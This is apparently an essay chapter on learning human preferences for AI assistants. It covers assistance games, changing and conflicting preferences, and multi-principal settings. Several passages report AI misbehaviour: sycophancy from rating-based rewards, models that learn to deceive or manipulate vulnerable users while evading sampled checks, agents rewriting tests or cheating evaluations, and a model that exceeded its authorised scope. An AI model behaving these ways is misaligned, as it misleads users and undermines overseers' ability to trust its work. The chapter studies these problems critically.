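Personal feedback brings back the problem that a person's approval is only a proxy for what helps them. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them whether or not they were right. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI blamed several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward that had been holding sycophancy in check. The users who tried the update beforehand seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it even though some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

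*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studies language models trained on the approval of simulated users, in settings such as therapy-like conversations and booking services. The models learned to manipulate or deceive users when that earned better ratings. Even when only 2 per cent of users were open to manipulation, a model could learn to recognise and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else. A developer who checked a random sample of conversations would probably see nothing wrong. Because the users were simulated, the study does not show how often this happens in products.

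*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that, across 11 models, assistants endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than other people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers more highly and were more willing to use it again. Some of these people may have been right about their conflict, so being less willing to reconcile isn't always a harm. But a model that agrees with everyone doesn't help them find out whether they are right, and training it on their ratings would reinforce this behaviour.

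Personalised rewards could make this worse, because a reward model for one user can learn which praise that person likes, whereas a model for the average user learns that people like some praise. Clarifying questions are safer in this respect, because the user says what they want before they have an answer to approve of.

### Reward hacking in current systems

Sycophancy is one of many ways a language model can score well without doing what its developers intended. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) sorts these ways by what the model exploits. At the simplest level, the model exaggerates surface features that raters tend to like, such as length, confidence or agreement. It may also take a shortcut to a correct result, such as guessing the answer and inventing the reasoning afterwards. A more capable model can exploit weaknesses in the judge that scores it.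 An agent with access to files and tools can even rewrite the tests its code is supposed to pass.

Wang and colleagues explain these cases by compression. A reward reduces many qualities to one number, so a valid proof and a fabricated one may get the same score, and training favours whichever is easier to produce. This explanation fits the cases well, but it doesn't predict which qualities a given reward will lose or when a model will discover that it can score well without them. That depends on the judge and the model's abilities.

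Flattery doesn't affect automatic checks, such as unit tests for code, but a model can still cheat on them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, its figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours depending on how it scored cheating. Counting a cheating run as a success credits the model with work it may not be able to do, while counting it as a failure may overlook that the model could have done the work honestly. The gap of more than twentyfold means that passing the test was a poor guide to whether this model had done the task.

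In September 2026, Reuters reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. The cause could be a reward for finishing tasks that gave too little weight to how the model finished them, but the model might also have misinterpreted its limits or failed to apply them in new situations. A flawed reward would be a specification error. The other two problems would call for clearer instructions or better training, even if the reward were right.

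### When the assistant should not follow the user

Limits on what an assistant will do often protect people outside the conversation. If a user asks for help breaking into a neighbour's email account, the assistant should refuse even if it infers the user's objective perfectly. In an assistance game with a single user, the reward counts only what the user wants, so unless the user cares about the neighbour, the designer has to account for the neighbour's interests.

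RLHF often does this by including the protection in the same reward as everything else. Siththaranjan and colleagues studied a public dataset in which annotators judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. They trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested them on "jailbreaks", prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving a harmful answer. The table shows how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one, and how often it agreed with annotators about helpfulness on ordinary prompts.

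| Reward model | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, standard training | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, cautious about disagreement | 13.4% | 66.2% |

When a single reward covers both helpfulness and harmlessness, a sufficiently helpful answer can outweigh the harm it does. The cautious version predicts a range of scores for each answer and uses one near the bottom, so an answer that looks excellent by one standard and terrible by the other gets a low score. This nearly halved how often the harmful answer got the higher score, though it still did more than one time in eight. Accuracy on helpfulness fell by only 2 points.

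Caution of this kind also penalises merely divisive answers as if they were harmful. It would mark down onion soup because 40 per cent of people rank it last, even for a user who loves it and is eating alone. When people disagree about soup, the assistant has a reason to ask the user. That reason doesn't extend to disagreement about helping with a break-in, because the user can't consent on the neighbour's behalf.

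When a user and the designer want different things, who bears the consequences is a better guide to what the assistant should do than how much they disagree. If a cook wants shorter recipes, the designer's preference for detail is no reason to refuse. If the cook tells the assistant to leave the allergy warnings off a menu because they look untidy, the diners bear the risk, and the assistant should keep the warnings or decline to make the menu. A limit that protects only the designer's revenue or taste doesn't have the same authority as one that protects other people.

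Clarifying questions also work less well when others are at risk, because a user who means harm has a reason to lie. Suppose 99 per cent of the people who make a certain request would each gain 1 point from an answer, and the rest would each use it to do 200 points of harm to someone else. Answering everyone loses about 1 point per request on average. Asking about the purpose doesn't help if everyone gives the same innocent reply, so the assistant does better to refuse everyone, or to give only the part of the answer that couldn't be used for harm. Such limits deny the 99 per cent a legitimate benefit, which is a good reason to keep the limits narrow and to check that the harm is as likely and as large as the designer believes.

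## People whose preferences change, conflict or are not yet formed

An assistant that infers a hidden objective usually assumes it belongs to one person, stays the same, and covers every choice that will come up. The regret bound for assistance games, for instance, holds only if the sequence of preferences is fixed before play begins. But people acquire new tastes, sometimes because of the assistant. They also have no settled view on many questions, and they share spaces such as kitchens and roads with people who want different things.

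### When the assistant can change what the person wants

Micah Carroll, who led the 2019 kitchen experiment, later studied people whose rewards change over time. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) adds a variable $\theta$ to the usual decision problem to represent the person's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. In an assistance game, $\theta$ is drawn once and stays fixed, but in this model every action can change both the world and $\theta$. A person can then value the same meal differently at different times, so the designer has to decide which $\theta$ counts.

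Suppose an assistant cooks for someone on two evenings. The person initially prefers tomato soup, but the tomatoes are far away, so the soup always arrives late. On the first evening, the assistant can change this preference either by serving onion soup, which the person gets used to, or by serving tomato soup and falsely claiming that tomatoes are unhealthy. The table gives invented values for one evening.

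| Served | Worth to someone who prefers tomato | Worth to someone who prefers onion |
|---|---|---|
| Tomato soup | 4 | 2 |
| Tomato soup with the false claim | 3 | 2 |
| Onion soup | 1 | 9 |

The designer could judge both evenings by the person's initial preference, judge each evening by the preference the person has at the time, or judge both by the final preference:

$$U_{\text{initial}} = \sum_t R_{\theta_0}, \qquad U_{\text{current}} = \sum_t R_{\theta_t}, \qquad U_{\text{final}} = \sum_t R_{\theta_H}.$$

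| First evening, then second | Initial | Current | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato, then tomato | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Tomato with the false claim, then onion | 4 | 12 | 11 |
| Onion, then onion | 2 | 10 | 18 |

Each column has a different best plan. An assistant that maximises the current preference earns 8 points if it gives the person what they want, but 12 if it lies to them first.

Judging each moment by the preferences a person has at that moment rewards a system for making people easier to please. Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks come close to this standard. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. The system loses 100 points at first because Bob dislikes this, but it earns 100 at every later step, so influencing him yields a net gain from the third step. Carroll and colleagues also prove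 a result for a person who has two possible preferences and can change permanently from one to the other. If the best long-run average reward is higher after the change than without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always cause the change.

Shortening the horizon removes that incentive but can create others. A system that optimizes only for the next click will choose clickbait, which gets the click but later loses the user's trust, while a system with a longer horizon may not.

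Judging an outcome by a person's final preferences has the advantage of hindsight, because people often understand an experience better once it is over. But this standard ignores every objection the person had before they changed, so any method of producing a satisfied person counts as a success. Carroll and colleagues think standard RLHF resembles this standard, because annotators judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them.

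Judging an assistant by the user's initial preference protects the tomato-lover from the lie, but it can also trap people. If Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the best policy by this standard keeps him one and draws him back if he begins to lose interest. The standard also doesn't remove the incentive to change people. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although being one wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition encourages him until he becomes a poet and hates it. It should then keep encouraging him, according to his initial preference.

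The numbers alone don't determine which standard is right. In the onion plan, the user may have discovered a dish they love, or the assistant may have worn them down. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about Bob's case, where a different story with the same mathematics can make the influence seem desirable.

Carroll and colleagues propose a more cautious standard, under which the assistant may act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing according to every preference the person could come to have. Among the policies that pass, it chooses one that can't be made better for one preference without becoming worse for another. Suppose that without the assistant the person eats bread, which is worth 3 an evening to a tomato-lover and 2 to an onion-lover. Serving tomato soup twice passes, and both plans that change the person's taste fail. But if bread is worth 5 to an onion-lover,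 tomato soup fails as well, because an onion-lover would rather have bread. The assistant must then do nothing because of a preference that the person doesn't have and may never acquire. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that doing nothing may often be the only option that passes.

These problems matter little for an assistant that cooks one meal or books one hotel, because the person's preferences will hardly change in that time. They matter far more for a tutor, companion or recommender system that someone uses for years. For these systems, "serve the user's objective" is an incomplete instruction, even if the assistant knows exactly what the user wants at each moment. The assistance approach can still be used, but somebody has to add rules about what influence on the user is acceptable. A ban on deception would rule out the false claim without settling which preference counts. Under that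 rule, the assistant could offer onion soup, mention that people tend to get used to it, and let the person decide.

But asking people beforehand doesn't always settle the matter. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who tells her assistant to refuse her future requests for unhealthy food and later tells it to ignore that instruction. Their model can't directly represent a person's wishes about their own future preferences, and even if it could, the assistant would still have to choose between Alice's earlier and later instructions.

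Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that alignment should mainly concern how AI systems influence the development of people's preferences. They draw on psychological research suggesting that making a choice can strengthen a weak or uncertain preference, and that answers depend on the wording and order of questions. A clarifying question may therefore help create the preference the assistant was trying to discover. They want changes in preference to be coherent, based on good information, free of manipulation and acceptable to the person on reflection, and they want people to keep their ability to act.

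These criteria would count against the false claim and probably allow the bowl of onion soup. But a system that manages how people's preferences develop needs a standard for good development, and whoever writes that standard gains influence over what people come to want. It seems safer to limit a system's influence on preferences than to set targets for that influence.

### Preferences that are not there to find

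Stuart Armstrong objects to the assumption that people know their own reward. On his account, a person has many partial models of the world and, within each, clear preferences about familiar situations. The person has no complete reward to report until one is built from these.

Suppose someone says they want money, and confirms it when the assistant checks. An assistant that assumes the person knows their reward may take this as the final answer and pursue money at the expense of everything else. One that assumes a partial model would ask about situations where money doesn't bring its usual benefits, such as being rich but unable to buy anything. Armstrong thinks the usual assumption, that people know their reward, is harmless in many circumstances and disastrous only when a system pushes it to an extreme.

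The assistance approach can remedy part of this problem. As in inverse reward design, an assistant could rely on the answer "money" only in familiar situations. But more caution can't help the assistant learn a preference the user hasn't formed yet.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that preferences are the wrong target for alignment altogether. One reason is that some options are incomparable. They give the example of someone deciding whether to stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or move to a country with material security but no political freedom. This person may think neither option is better, without thinking them equally good. If the options were equal, an extra £100 for staying would settle the matter:

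$$u(\text{stay}) = u(\text{go}) \;\Rightarrow\; u(\text{stay} + £100) > u(\text{go}).$$

If the person is still undecided after the offer, no single number for each option can represent their view. If they choose each option about half the time, a reward model trained on those choices will wrongly represent them as indifferent.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, so a list of preferences leaves out information an assistant needs in new situations. For example, two people might always choose tomato soup over onion soup, one because she is allergic to onions and the other because he is tired of them. Leeks are closely related to onions and may endanger the first person, but an assistant that knows only the two people's choices can't tell which of them to protect.

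One proposal is to align each AI system with standards suited to its role. Under this proposal, a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. A general-purpose assistant should act as a good assistant would, admitting its uncertainty about what the person wants, respecting the values behind a request and refusing to harm others. If someone were deciding whether to emigrate, it would help them understand the options without pretending to know which is best. The people a system affects should negotiate these standards, or developers should use standards that those people would agree to.

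Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think developers already do something like this. RLHF annotators usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than whether they would want it for themselves.

A defender of preferences can accept much of this. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree that a single reward can work for narrow tasks, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people readily trade cost against quality. Many apparent changes of preference also come from learning, and an assistant can handle them by aiming for what the person would want if they were better informed. In the kitchen, the assistant would serve what the cook would choose if they knew how long the walk to the tomatoes takes.

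There is also a formal argument for preferences when a system serves many people. Suppose that the system and all the people obey the axioms of expected utility theory and share the same beliefs, and that the system always prefers what everyone prefers. The economist John Harsanyi proved that the system must then maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities:

$$U(x) = w_1 U_1(x) + \dots + w_n U_n(x).$$

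A system that follows norms incompatible with any such sum must therefore break the axioms or sometimes prefer an option that everyone likes less. This is a drawback, but the argument doesn't apply to people who find some options incomparable, because their preferences already break the axioms.

I think the better defence is that standards also need a justification. If a standard for good assistance repeatedly stops people from getting what they want, and protects nobody, it is probably a bad standard. People's preferences are the most obvious evidence that a standard is failing in this way, and they also affect which standards people will agree to. Training on judgments about good assistance also creates another proxy, which a model can exploit just as it exploits a reward for helpfulness.

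The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still want an assistant to learn each user's preferences, and they treat those preferences as evidence of the user's values. Their argument does not rule out assistance games for tasks where people can say which result is better. For a hard choice such as whether to emigrate, the shared reward that defines the game may not exist, and an assistant that invents one will make the decision for the person.

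*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) objects that current fine-tuning methods treat preferences and the values behind them as if they were the same for everyone and never changed. Separate reward models for each user account for differences between people but not for changes over time. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026), a workshop paper, argues that AI shouldn't follow people's aggregate preferences, because even coherent and legitimate preferences often lead societies into dysfunction. That may be true of some preferences, but people also disagree about their aspirations, and somebody would have to choose among them.

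### Several people and one assistant

In an assistance game with one person, that person gains by teaching the assistant what they want. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) shows that this may not hold when the assistant serves several people. Each person has a private reward, and the assistant maximises some combination of them, such as the sum or the reward of whoever is worst off. The assistant still has no goal of its own, but each person now has a reason to skew the combination in their own favour.

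Suppose two people share a pot of soup. Ana wants half of the vegetables to be tomatoes, and Ben wants all of them to be. Each first makes a soup alone, and the assistant then cooks with the average of the two proportions. If both are honest, it uses 75 per cent tomatoes. If Ana makes a soup without any tomatoes, the average falls to 50 per cent, which is what she wants. Ben can't raise it again, because he is already at 100 per cent.

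To lie, Ana has to make a soup she doesn't like. Suppose she loses one point for each percentage point a soup is from her ideal. Lying loses her 50 points on each soup she demonstrates and saves her 25 on each soup the assistant makes later, so she benefits only if the assistant makes more than twice as many soups as she does.

Fickinger and colleagues apply two theorems by the philosopher Allan Gibbard to the case where demonstrations matter little compared with what the assistant does later. They ask when everyone has a strategy that is best whatever the others do. If the assistant's rule involves no chance, such strategies exist only if there are just two possible outcomes or one person decides alone. If the rule does involve chance, it must choose at random among rules that each either allow only two outcomes or let one person choose from a menu of lotteries. For example, the assistant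 could draw a name and cook that person's favourite dish. Nobody would gain by lying, but the assistant might ignore a soup that everyone likes almost as much as their favourite.

These theorems assume that people could have any preferences. If instead everyone has an ideal proportion of tomatoes and likes a soup less the further it is from that ideal, an assistant serving three people can use the middle of their three ideals rather than the average. None of them can then pull the result towards their own ideal by exaggerating. The theorems don't show how often people will lie or how much harm it will do.

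Fickinger and colleagues tested a common inference method that pools two people's demonstrations and infers a single reward from them. The test used simulated people and a grid with three features, A, B and C. The second person valued A at 0.9, B at 1 and C at 0. When the first person cared only about A, the second person did best by demonstrating honestly. When the first person cared only about C, an approximate solver found that the second person could gain by giving a misleading demonstration.

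Their remedy is to make demonstrations count. People take turns controlling the system and live with the results, so each lie has an immediate cost. Let $R^*$ be the value of a person's favourite option and $\Delta$ the gap between it and their next best. If someone has $T$ turns and picks their favourite in less than a fraction $\gamma$ of them, the lies cost at least $(1-\gamma)T\Delta$. When the assistant then acts only once, the lies can gain at most $R^*$. Honesty is therefore better when

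$$T > \frac{R^*}{(1-\gamma)\,\Delta}.$$

If $R^*$ is 0.5, $\Delta$ is 0.1 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, each person needs more than 50 turns. By the same reasoning, an assistant acting 100 times would need more than 5,000 turns from each person, which would leave it little to contribute. Shorter demonstrations help less. When three people choose among three options by plurality vote, and demonstrations get as much time as the assistant's own actions, one ninth of the possible preferences are open to manipulation if people announce their choices but not if they demonstrate them.

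Even when people honestly demonstrate their favourites, the assistant can miss the option that is best for the group. Suppose three people each have a different favourite soup, worth 0.51 to them, and all value leek soup at 0.49. Leek soup is worth 1.47 to the group and each favourite only 0.51, but nobody makes leek soup if they all demonstrate their favourites. Fickinger and colleagues propose a second mechanism, in which the assistant carries out a person's choice only if that person hasn't chosen it before, and occasionally acts at random. This gives people a reason to reveal their whole ranking.

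In the worst case, the best of $M$ options may be worth more to the group than what the mechanism achieves, by a factor that grows no faster than $\sqrt{M \log M}$. For 100 options, this bound is about 21 if the unstated constant is 1.

The theorems apply to any method of combining people's wishes, including assistance games. They also mean that an assistant serving a group can't assume its members will teach it honestly because they share its objective. It can still help if the group has decided how to weigh its members' interests and has some protection against misreporting. But it can't work out from their behaviour whether to maximise their total welfare or protect whoever is worst off.

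### Aligned for whom, and at what cost

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) describes the structure of alignment using the principal-agent framework from economics, which studies what goes wrong when one party delegates a task to another. LaCroix argues that misalignment can arise from the system's objective, from differences in the information people and the system have, or from conflicts among the people whose interests are at stake. Fixing one of these doesn't fix the others, so he thinks we should ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what trade-offs.

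His main example is predictive policing. Its stated purpose is to reduce crime, but the software learns from arrest records, which largely reflect where the police have been. It sends more police to the same neighbourhoods, they make more arrests, and the new records seem to confirm the prediction. The people who live there have little access to the system or power to correct it. In the kitchen, the onion agent may likewise suit an owner who wants as many soups as possible while failing the tomato cook. Calling the agent "aligned" without saying for whom hides this conflict.

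LaCroix also proposes that alignment becomes harder as systems become more general, spread to more settings and affect more kinds of people. He contrasts general-purpose models with AlphaFold, which has the narrow, well-defined task of predicting protein structures. The claim is plausible, but he presents it as a structural one and doesn't test it. A more capable model may understand individual users better, which would offset some of the added difficulty.

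One response to disagreement about values is to agree on a fair decision procedure. LaCroix replies that this can reduce conflict over who decides, but the resulting objective may still be a poor proxy and people may still be unable to check what the system does. He recommends institutions such as independent audits, liability rules and ways for affected people to contest decisions. People outside an assistance game must therefore choose whose rewards it includes and be able to revise that choice.

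I think he goes too far in claiming that nobody can measure degrees of misalignment for sufficiently complex objectives. He argues that designers could use a reliable measure to build a better proxy, so the lack of a good proxy implies the lack of a good measure. But some measures are too slow or expensive for training and still useful for testing. Developers could ask people a year later whether an assistant had helped them, or give participants private goals and record how many they achieved. Neither would capture everything that matters, but either could show whether one assistant helps the tomato cook more than another, and how much that harms everyone else in the kitchen.
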